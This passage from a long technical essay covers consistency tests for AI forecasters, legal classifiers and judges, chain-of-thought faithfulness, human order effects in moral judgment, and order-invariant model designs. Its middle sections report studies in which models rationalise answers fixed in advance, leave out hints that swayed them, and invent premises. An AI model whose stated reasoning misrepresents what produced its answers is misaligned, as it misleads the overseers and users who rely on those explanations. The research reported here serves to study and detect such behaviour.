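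Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that generates related questions, applies the trader's corrections and returns the corrected forecast for the original question. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. In the trader example, the correction guarantees a gain only for the two forecasts combined, so if the event happens, moving the original forecast from 50% to 45% makes it worse.

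Training for accuracy seems to help consistency more. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions with known outcomes. Its violations on the checks from Paleka and colleagues fell by 15% overall, although the training didn't target consistency. The model did worse on the negation check.

Work from 2026 replaces the list of checks with a single test that covers every rule of probability. The test checks for a Dutch book, a combination of bets against a set of probabilities that guarantees a profit. A theorem by de Finetti, separate from his result on exchangeable data, shows that the set is coherent (it fits some possible probability distribution) exactly when no Dutch book exists. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that a set of forecasts that passes this test can't fail any other coherence test on the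 same data.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied the test to 15 models. Each model gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events about a stock's return on the next day, such as a small rise or any fall, and a computer found the most profitable set of bets. The forecasts could be made coherent by changing each probability by at most the profit per dollar staked, and no smaller limit would suffice. Since the true probabilities are coherent, at least one forecast must be wrong by at least that much. This minimum error averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent.

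Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, measured by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, compared with 101 in coherence. Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

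Consistency also depends on how the questions are asked. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models gave very consistent probabilities for the possible outcomes of a single event, such as Bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), different models each supplied the probability of one outcome. Three models, each asked about a different party's chance of winning the 2026 election for governor of New York, gave 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%. A developer who splits a forecast between several models therefore has to check the combined result.

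### Which uses an inconsistency spoils

A violation proves an error of a certain size somewhere in a set of forecasts, and whether that error matters depends on what the forecasts are for. Fluri and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that such failures make any forecast by these models "inherently untrustworthy", just as it would be wrong to call Leela a bad chess player because of a wrong rating.

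Inconsistent forecasts do the most harm when someone combines them. If a planner weights the cost of each outcome by probabilities that add up to 133%, and the costs are similar, the expected cost will be about a third too high. Anyone who offers bets at inconsistent odds can lose money whatever the outcome.

Two answers to the same question can also lead to different decisions when they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, tested this with made-up populations whose exact probabilities they could calculate. In one case the true probability was 69%. Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities, gave 84% when asked about the event directly and 97% when asked to choose between two options. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for passing the question to someone else, so that answering makes sense only at 90% or more. A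 user who gets 84% would pass and incur a penalty of 0.10, while one who gets 97% would answer and incur an expected penalty of 0.31. Across 1,000 such cases, the choice of format changed the decision 32.8% of the time.

Averaging the two forecasts doesn't always help. The average here is 90.5%, just over the threshold, so the user would answer and incur the higher expected loss. Choosing one of the two forecasts at random would give an average loss of 0.20. Averaging guarantees an expected Brier score at least as good as a random choice would give, but it doesn't guarantee an expected loss as low for a particular decision.

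If both answers are on the same side of the decision threshold, the inconsistency doesn't change the decision. A town that evacuates whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10% will evacuate whether the forecast is 60% or 70%. Similarly, a forecaster who is often off by five percentage points can still sort likely events from unlikely ones.

Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Jev's two forecasts differed by 13 points, so their average error had to be at least 6.5 points, but it was actually 21. Across the four systems that Chen and Li tested, the minimum error implied by disagreement was only 11% to 52% of the actual average error. More consistent systems also weren't always more accurate. Kev, an open model, was slightly more accurate than Jev overall, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to a total that was off from 100% by an average of 51 points, compared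 with 9 for Jev.

### Human rights and bail

The legal tests by Fluri and colleagues concern decisions about individual people. One test used a small language model trained to predict, from a list of facts, whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The model was right on about 82% of test cases. The researchers took 500 cases, had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact at a time, and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same.

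Rewording a random fact flipped the prediction only when the model had been close to 50%. When the fact the model weighted most was reworded, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", while only 7% changed in the other direction. As in chess, random changes made the model look much more reliable than directed ones did. The rewording wasn't always exact. One printed paraphrase turns a village into a town, which probably didn't matter in that case but could in another.

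For bail, the researchers used the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each should be released. They created ten variants of each suspect, five with a clearly worse record and five with a clearly better one, by changing the charge or the number of earlier offences. A worse record should never improve a suspect's chance of release. They asked about bail rather than the risk of another crime because that risk might not rise with every extra offence.

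At temperature 0, the decision moved the wrong way for 78 suspects (5%) on at least one variant. Most of these changes were to or from "undecided". Only ten were complete reversals. In seven of them, a better record changed the decision from release to detention, and in the other three, a worse record changed it from detention to release.

Ten reversals among 1,560 suspects would be a good result for a chess engine, whose mistakes tend to matter little over many games. But a suspect usually gets one decision, and the court's average record does not help someone who was detained but would have been released with one more conviction. Fluri and colleagues consider even one such case unacceptable in a system that courts use, and this strict standard is easier to defend for bail decisions than for forecasts.

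## Comparison questions asked both ways and the reasoning behind the answers

Many language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a verdict, and people often read it to decide whether to trust the verdict. Reasoning is unsound if it contains a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. It is unfaithful if it misrepresents what produced the answer, as when a manager hires someone out of friendship but cites their experience. If the friend is the best candidate, the argument is sound but still unfaithful.

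An order test can prove that reasoning is unsound. Suppose a model concludes that one book is longer than another, then concludes the opposite when the books are listed in reverse order. At least one of its arguments must contain a false premise or a faulty step, because sound arguments can't reach contradictory conclusions. But both arguments may still be faithful, meaning that they accurately describe how the model reached its answers. For example, the model might have recalled a different page count each time and based its answer on it.

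### Building the pairs

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2025) tried to infer unfaithful reasoning from contradictory answers. They asked models questions such as "Is X longer than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y longer than X?" If the lengths differ, the right answer to exactly one of these questions is Yes. Answering Yes to both or No to both is a flip, because either way the model judges X longer in one conversation and Y longer in the other.

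The questions came from 29 sets of facts, such as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the latitudes of cities. To make the questions hard, the researchers paired fairly obscure items with fairly close values. ChatGPT-4o then filtered out ambiguous questions by checking first whether each question had more than one reading, and then whether the original and reversed questions had opposite answers. This left 4,834 pairs.

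To test the filter, one of the researchers labelled a sample of questions without seeing the filter's decisions. The filter had rejected 45 of the 56 questions the researcher found ambiguous, but also 73 clear ones. About 2% of the pairs that passed were ambiguous.

Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers called a pair of questions unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards Yes or No on that kind of question by at least 5 points, and it had to do worse on the question whose right answer went against that lean. The result differs from an ordinary flip rate because it leaves out contradictions that run against the lean and includes pairs where the model is right ten times out of ten on one question and five times out of ten on the other.

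| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
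| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table says little about the strongest models of late 2026.

The low rates are also hard to interpret, because 2% of the pairs are probably still ambiguous and nine of the 15 rates are below that. One of the unfaithful pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 thinking tokens is about the area of Mérida, which is listed as 27 km² on Spanish Wikipedia and 59 km² on English Wikipedia. One for DeepSeek R1 is about whether a county is north of a city, when only the county's northern tip is. Earlier, weaker versions of the filter gave rates from 3.2% to 19.6%.

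Claude's 0.04% partly reflects how often it abstained. With 1,024 thinking tokens, it failed to give a clear answer at least once on 27% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with 64,000 tokens.

Ambiguity can't explain the highest rates. On a new set of location questions, chosen to make the comparisons clearer, GPT-4o-mini's rate was still 9.1% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 4.7%. When the models could answer "N/A" to the original questions, the rates were 12.8% and 4.8%.

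### Whether the answer came before the argument

One pair of questions is about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their latitudes and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered No in 126 of 200 runs, often on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Comparing latitudes again would have led it to answer Yes.

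Arcuschin and colleagues infer that a model can lean towards Yes or No before it starts to reason, and then construct an argument for that answer. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation. The reasoning is unfaithful because it presents the argument as the source of the answer and omits the model's initial bias.

They also consider a rival explanation, that the wording of a question changes which facts the model recalls. For example, asking whether a book is longer than another might lead the model to recall a high page count. The model would then really use that number to reach its answer, and its stated reasoning would leave out only the effect of the wording.

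The river example counts against this explanation, because the model had both locations right and changed its standard of comparison. But among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the median share of those pairs in which the argument changed and the facts did not was only 18%. The median share in which only the facts changed was 52%, so this explanation remains possible for about half of the pairs.

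Some of the changes look too convenient to be random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking compared the release dates of two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. It said *Taal* came later in all 25 runs of one question, and *Puratchikkaaran* came later in 23 of 25 runs of the reverse. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but placed the other film before or after it to fit a Yes answer. Asked directly for that film's date, it gave years from 1987 to 2013. If its guesses had not depended on the question, both questions would have received a mixture of answers. The result therefore rules out random recall, but the wording may still have steered what the model recalled. The model expressed doubt about the dates in about a third of its reasoning traces, but never in its final responses.

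The researchers also trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from before it began to reason. The best probe explained about two thirds of the variation in how often the model answered Yes to different kinds of question. This supports the idea that the model leans toward Yes or No before it reasons. However, the result is the best from many layers and positions in one model, and the probe predicts the lean for a kind of question rather than the answer to any particular one.

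Smaller models provide more direct evidence that a model can build an argument to fit an answer that something else has fixed. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) predicted the final answers of five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models from their activations just before the reasoning began. On two of four tasks, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite answer as the models wrote, the models often changed their answers, and some invented premises to support the new ones, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

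On logic problems, however, where writing out the steps generally improved accuracy most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. This suggests that the models worked out part of the answer as they wrote.

The paired questions show that wording and order can change a verdict without the explanation mentioning it, at least for the models with high rates. Some of those cases are probably rationalisation, but for many the evidence doesn't settle whether the answer or the argument came first.

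### Influences that explanations leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the order of options can influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave models several worked examples before each question, with the options in the examples reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the new question, and their explanations supported that choice without mentioning the pattern.

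The order carried some information in that test, unlike in an ordinary order test. A person who had seen several right answers in a row at (A) might reasonably guess (A) again. The explanations were flawed because they left out this pattern.

A similar pattern had almost no effect on newer models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical questions, after three examples in which the right answer was always option B. When the right answer was a different option, the models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. Their explanations never mentioned position, but position hardly affected their answers, and three examples make a weak pattern. When a hint explicitly named a wrong option, though, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases,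 and the other two models almost never did.

Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, mention such influences more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When this changed the model's answer, DeepSeek R1 mentioned the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Models mentioned subtler cues less often. When a black square marked the right answers in the worked examples and one option in the new question, R1 mentioned the square's influence 25% of the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?", no model reliably mentioned that the question had changed its answer.

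Later estimates vary widely. A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, cited in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), put the rate at 39% for DeepSeek R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's own test of 12 open-weight reasoning models found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will miss most of them. The rate also depends on the scoring method, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

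These tests mostly use hints that a model can easily quote, such as a professor's opinion. The order in which a question names two things is much less conspicuous, so a model that acknowledges the opinion may still not mention the order.

### Opposite arguments for the same design

Newer models still argue for opposite answers on harder material when the order is reversed. In *Tampered ML* (October 2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues had models pick the sounder of two nearly identical designs for machine-learning experiments, one of which had a planted flaw. The models judged each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders.

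| Model | Flip rate, one pair of orders | Reasoning named the planted flaw, when right in one order only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86% |

The flip rates are high partly because the researchers removed pairs that were easy for some models. They also ran each order only once, so chance may have caused some of the flips. But when a model was right in only one order, that order often had the sound design first, which chance alone wouldn't produce.

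The arguments sometimes contradicted each other outright. One model called a design's exclusion of failed cases a red flag when the question was asked in one order and a perfect solution when it was asked in the other.

The last column suggests that the model's reasons for the right verdict had substance. Ebadian and colleagues gave another model a description of each planted flaw and asked whether the reasoning behind the right verdict had identified it. The reasoning usually had identified the flaw and explained why it mattered. So a flip doesn't show that the argument for the right verdict was a pretext. The model could find the flaw in one order, but in the other it missed the flaw or gave it too little weight. The audit shows that the reasoning mentioned the flaw, but it can't prove that finding the flaw caused the right verdict.

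Order also affected confidence and reasoning when the verdict stayed the same, which a test that records only verdicts would miss. Several models, especially the Claude Opus models, reported less confidence and wrote longer reasoning when the sound design came second on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

A tester could also compare the explanations. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a measure for judges that see misleading labels on two summaries. For items where the verdict doesn't change, the measure is the distance between the two explanations after each is converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The same measure could work for a change of order, but the tester would need to repeat the same order to get a baseline, because a model rarely words an explanation the same way twice.

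### The same verdict from a shortcut

Suppose a judge always prefers the longer of two answers. It compares a 200-word answer with a 120-word one, picks the longer one and gives thoroughness as its reason. When the order is swapped, it picks the same answer for the same reason. Its flip rate is zero, but if the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, it gets the other 40 wrong. In the 60 it gets right, the longer answer may be more thorough, but the judge chose it for its length.

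The same can happen with comparison questions. A model might always pick the book with the longer title as the one with more pages. It would then answer Yes to one question and No to the reverse, whatever page counts it cited. A stable verdict is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is sound or honestly reported. To detect a shortcut, a tester has to change the feature the shortcut relies on, for example by padding the shorter of two answers without adding anything useful.

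Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found a shortcut of this kind in older judges. They labelled one of two pieces of creative writing as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first piece changed by 71 percentage points after the swap, yet its stated reasons never mentioned the dates. An order test would probably miss this bias, because each label would move with its text.

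A correct answer can also rest on an argument with a gap. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, a competition problem that asks for all whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The model correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But for larger n, it had tried only one set of numbers with n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out all the rest. When the researchers reran problems on which models had taken such shortcuts, 65% of the new attempts also contained one. So both the right answer and the gap in the argument can recur from run to run.

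Sometimes the written reasoning has little effect on the answer. Cox and colleagues took questions that their small models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. The models could still be influenced by the text, since answers changed more often when the researchers inserted misleading reasoning instead. On one task, every model changed more than half of its answers.

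Written reasoning may matter least when the verdict is stable. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly small models favoured an answer before they reasoned. On common-sense questions, when Mistral-7B had a stronger initial preference, its reasoning tended to be shorter and was more likely to support its initial answer. Under the margin model, strong preferences are also the ones that survive reordering. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether reasoning matters less for stable verdicts, and the link may not hold for larger models or for problems that need several steps.

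Explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that, on average, a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its behaviour. About 7% of explanations from frontier models were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong, compared with about 15% for two small models. Unlike an order test, which checks only the verdict, this kind of test checks the explanation itself.

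## Order effects in human judgment, and order that matters

Since the 1990s, psychologists have found that people may judge a moral dilemma differently depending on which dilemma they read before it. Philosophers were debating whether this makes moral judgment unreliable before AI judges existed, and they still disagree.

Many of the experiments use the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In another, Push, someone can save the five only by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. People usually rate Push as worse, although one person dies and five live in both. The doctrine of double effect supports this judgment, since it holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them.

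### Testing moral philosophers

Early experiments mostly tested people with no training in philosophy, so philosophers could reply that experts would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes this reply, known as the expertise defense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested it by varying the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups read moral dilemmas. Order affected all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Of those who read Switch-type cases first, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who read Push-type cases first.

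*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment in which expertise had a better chance to reduce order effects. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. In Drop, a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path.

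| Case | Average rating if read first | Average rating if read second | Size of the shift (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The last column divides the shift by the standard deviation of the ratings, to make results on different scales comparable. Ratings of Switch shifted most, from slightly good to slightly bad. As a result, 24% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating if they read Switch first, compared with 45% if they read it second.

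Philosophers moved about as much as other academics. Neither familiarity with the trolley problem nor a stable prior opinion about it made the effect detectably smaller. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. With only 99 specialists, their larger rise could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that expertise helped.

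Thinking longer didn't reduce the order effect either. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest and were less likely to give the two cases the same rating, but the order affected their ratings just as much.

### From order effects to unreliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that such results undermine moral intuitions, meaning moral beliefs that people don't infer from other beliefs. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) sets out his argument step by step. If we ought to know that an intuition is unreliable, we need independent support for it. Intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where order or wording affects them. There are many such circumstances, and we ought to know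 this. In those circumstances, therefore, an intuition isn't justified without independent support.

In 2008, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg tested whether order affects judgments about knowledge. They used a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer about a man who, without knowing it, has acquired a perfect sense of temperature. He correctly believes that it is 71 degrees in his room, and participants were asked whether he knows it. People were less willing to say that he does just after reading about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing just after reading about a clear case of its absence. The researchers concluded that philosophers shouldn't base theories on such unstable responses.

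That effect has since become doubtful. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to replicate it. Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, argues that philosophers need to take the growing evidence of stability more seriously. The trolley effect has replicated more reliably. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found it twice, and several other teams have found it too.

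Demaree-Cotton accepts that the effects exist but argues that they are too small to support Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion. The second step of his argument requires that order or wording be likely enough to determine the belief, which depends on how many judgments would change. She blames the mistake partly on an inference that holds only if the order always decides the answer: if one order leads to a belief and the other to its opposite, only one can be right, so the intuition is right half the time.

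To estimate how often it does, she compares the groups in published experiments. In one, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Of the people who first read a version where the buyer was a stranger, 88% thought it worse to deceive a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton infers that order determined 22% of these judgments and that the other 78% would have been the same in either order. Across 30 statistically significant effects of order or wording, the share of unchanged judgments averaged 80% and ranged from 60% to 96%.

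Sinnott-Armstrong said that a belief with a 45% chance of error isn't justified, and Demaree-Cotton replies that 80% reliability may well be good enough. She also expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable than the ones researchers have tested, which mostly concern strange dilemmas on which people have no firm views.

The 80% figure doesn't measure reliability, however. If each judgment is either right or wrong, the bound for AI judges applies here too, so when reordering changes 20% of verdicts, the average error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Demaree-Cotton has a good reply to the claim that order effects prove general unreliability, but the same data can't show that moral intuitions are reliable.

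A small effect can also matter if mistakes have serious consequences. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) argues that these effects would cause trouble even if they touched only a minority of moral judgments. Several irrelevant influences may also act at once. If three of them each changed 20% of judgments independently, only about 51% would be unchanged by all three. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility but knew of no experiment testing whether such influences are independent.

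The main meta-analysis covers wording rather than order. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. For example, one group might read how many people a policy would save, while another read how many would die. In comparisons between groups, the average effect was 0.50 on the scale used in the table above. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for small studies with weak results that probably went unpublished. If ratings follow a bell curve and half the people approve under one wording, an effect of 0.50 means that 69% approve under the other, and 0.22 means that 59% do. The published order effects may shrink under a similar correction, since Demaree-Cotton averaged only statistically significant results.

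### Comparing groups and retesting individuals

A comparison between groups can't show how many people would change their minds. In the car example, the 22-point gap is the difference between the share of people whom the second order would turn against the statement and the share it would turn in favour. The same gap would appear if 22% changed in one direction and nobody in the other, or if 34% changed in one direction and 12% in the other, a total of 46%. The gap is therefore the minimum share who would change, and Demaree-Cotton's 80% is the maximum share who can have stayed the same, not an estimate of how many did. The same problem arose with the attack success rate, which stayed at 8.2% while 28 outcomes changed.

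McDonald and colleagues make a related objection to the 80% figure. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, also argue that group comparisons alone can't measure the extent of these effects, so they tested the same people under both versions. Such studies are less common. The meta-analysis drew on 86 articles that compared groups and 19 that retested individuals.

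One reason to compare groups is that people remember their first answer and may try to be consistent with it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw something like this when they gave each person two disaster scenarios, one described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. In the first scenario, 79% of philosophers chose the riskier policy if the description mentioned deaths, compared with 32% if it mentioned lives saved. The gap was smaller in the second scenario, perhaps because people anchored on their first answer.

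Waiting longer between tests reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds for other reasons. To measure how often that happens, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, in the same order, about a week apart. They changed the characters' names to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. The rate for individual dilemmas ranged from 8% to 20%.

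This is the human counterpart of a same-order repeat. A study that retests individuals in a new order has to subtract a baseline like this one, but a comparison between large random groups doesn't, because chance affects both groups about equally. The gap between 24% and 45% for Push and Switch is therefore good evidence that the sequence mattered, though it can't show how many people it affected.

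A group comparison also can't show whether order affects everyone occasionally or a few people every time. The repeats suggest that general instability, at least, is widespread, since 54% of people in that study reversed at least one rating but only about 5% reversed more than two of the six. Few seem to have been persuaded by a new argument, because people who had changed a rating were more likely to change it again in a third session.

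A tester can give a language model the same test twice with no memory carried over from the first attempt, provided that each call starts a new conversation. The tester can therefore count flips item by item, in both directions, and repeat each order to see whether the same items flip every time. Reporting only the average verdict for each order loses this item-level information.

For both people and models, it matters whether the changed verdicts were close calls. The trolley results partly fit the idea that they were, because Switch had average ratings near neutral and moved more than Push. But an even split among people doesn't mean each person is undecided. In another experiment in Demaree-Cotton's table, 46% of one group and 48% of the other thought it acceptable to push the man, so order made almost no difference although opinion was divided. The week-long study also found that reversals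 averaged 3.6 points on the seven-point scale, so many weren't small steps across the middle.

### When the order carries information

The case against moral intuitions assumes that the order of the dilemmas is irrelevant, which is less obvious than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated each case as they read it, so those who rated Switch second had already thought about Push. They might have noticed a reason against diverting the boxcar that people who rated Switch first missed. The share of participants who rated both cases equally has the same weakness as evidence, because it comes from the same two ratings.

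Learning probably doesn't explain the order effect in philosophers who already knew the cases well. Still, an order test is cleanest when people answer after reading everything, as an AI judge usually does. In these experiments, the question about the doctrine of double effect was the one answered that way, and the results were mixed. In 2012, philosophers' support for the doctrine differed by 16 percentage points between the two orders. In 2015, support was 59% with Switch first and 62% with Switch second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

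In other material, order is part of the content. "She took the pills and fell ill" suggests a different cause from "She fell ill and took the pills." If a proof defines a term in its first line and uses it in the fifth, a reader may be right to reject a shuffled version. In a survey, a question about marriage can affect how respondents understand a later question about their life in general. They may leave their marriage out of the later answer because they have just covered it, or give it more weight because it is on their mind.

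Search results are harder to test because shuffling them removes the evidence in their ranking. The tester can keep that evidence by writing each page's original rank next to its text before shuffling. Every version then contains the same information, so if the verdict still changes, the judge is responding to where the pages appear in the input. Dates can similarly preserve the order of events in a shuffled list.

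### Testing a model on both kinds of order

A good judge should use order when it is relevant and ignore it otherwise. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, looked for this behaviour in language models trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The models had from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and their training data contained 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. Each model predicts a participant's next choice from that person's earlier trials. Oh and Gobet shuffled those trials 50 times for each prediction and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied.

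In the first task, 768 people saw sets of three objects and judged which were similar. The experimenters had drawn the sets independently and gave no feedback, so the order of earlier sets should not affect a model's prediction. In the second, 1,295 people chose between amounts of money at different times, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling these trials produces a sequence the experiment could not have generated. Shuffling hardly changed the trained models' predictions in the first task but did change them in the second. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models use order only where it is informative.

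A good model would produce the first result, but so would a model that ignored the earlier trials completely. As with the approval gates, the order test needs a second test alongside it. Here the tester could replace a participant's earlier choices with someone else's and check whether the prediction changes.

The second result is harder to interpret, because the right prediction may not depend on the order. Suppose someone prefers $50 today to $60 next month, but would wait for $80. If their patience is constant, the smallest later payment they would wait for is between $60 and $80. This is true whichever question came first, even if the experimenter raised the offer because of the first answer. Order helps to predict the next choice only if something about the person changes, for instance if they become less patient or compare each offer with the last one. The models may have picked up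 such patterns, or they may have just reacted to a strange sequence.

The same applies to the first task. Even when the objects are drawn at random, a participant who gets tired halfway through will answer later questions differently. So whether order matters depends on both what the judge has to predict and how the material was arranged. Because the study has only one task of each kind, it is stronger evidence that shuffling can affect a model's responses differently in different tasks than that the model detects when order matters.

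### Deciding before the test

A tester can settle most cases with a few checks before running the judge:

1. Find out how the original order arose. A random or alphabetical order is usually safe to change, while an order based on time, quality or an author's plan may carry information.
2. Look for references between the parts, such as "the second image", "as shown above" or a term that an earlier part defines. Rewrite them so that they work in any order, or leave those items out.
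3. If the order carries information that a label can express, such as a rank or a date, add the label to each part before shuffling.
4. Ask someone who knows the subject to read a few shuffled versions and say whether the right answer is still the same. If it isn't, keep the parts that depend on each other together and shuffle only the rest.
5. Record the decision before looking at any verdicts. Otherwise it is too easy to find a reason afterwards why the order mattered on exactly the items that flipped.

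## Models trained or built to ignore order

Developers who decide that the order of some material shouldn't matter often try to stop the model from responding to it. Averaging verdicts over several orders does this without changing the model, but it multiplies the number of calls. Researchers have also rebuilt models to process a set of options identically in any order, and trained ordinary models to give the same answer in every order. Both approaches lower the flip rate, but they also make the order test less useful for judging whether the answers are right.

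### How order gets into a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a step called attention, each token takes in information from other tokens. Order affects this step because each token has a number for its position, and because a rule called the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. When a judge reads two answers, the second can therefore draw on the first, but not the reverse.

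Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) found in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* that removing only one of these influences can make a model more sensitive to order. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that reads images and text, 75 four-option questions in all 24 orders. It gave the same answer in every order on 49% of the questions. That share fell to 20% when the researchers tied only the position numbers to the content of the options, so that shuffling no longer changed the numbers, and to 27% when they tied only the mask to the content. Tying both raised it to 96%, but average accuracy fell from 39% to 32%.

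### Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, remove both influences and then restore the word order that a model needs:

1. They delete the position numbers.
2. They lift the causal mask from the prompt, so that every token in it can draw on every other. The model now has no information about order at all, even within a sentence.
3. They number the tokens again, but start every option at the same number. If the question takes up positions 0 to 5, each option begins at 6.
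4. They stop the options from drawing on one another.

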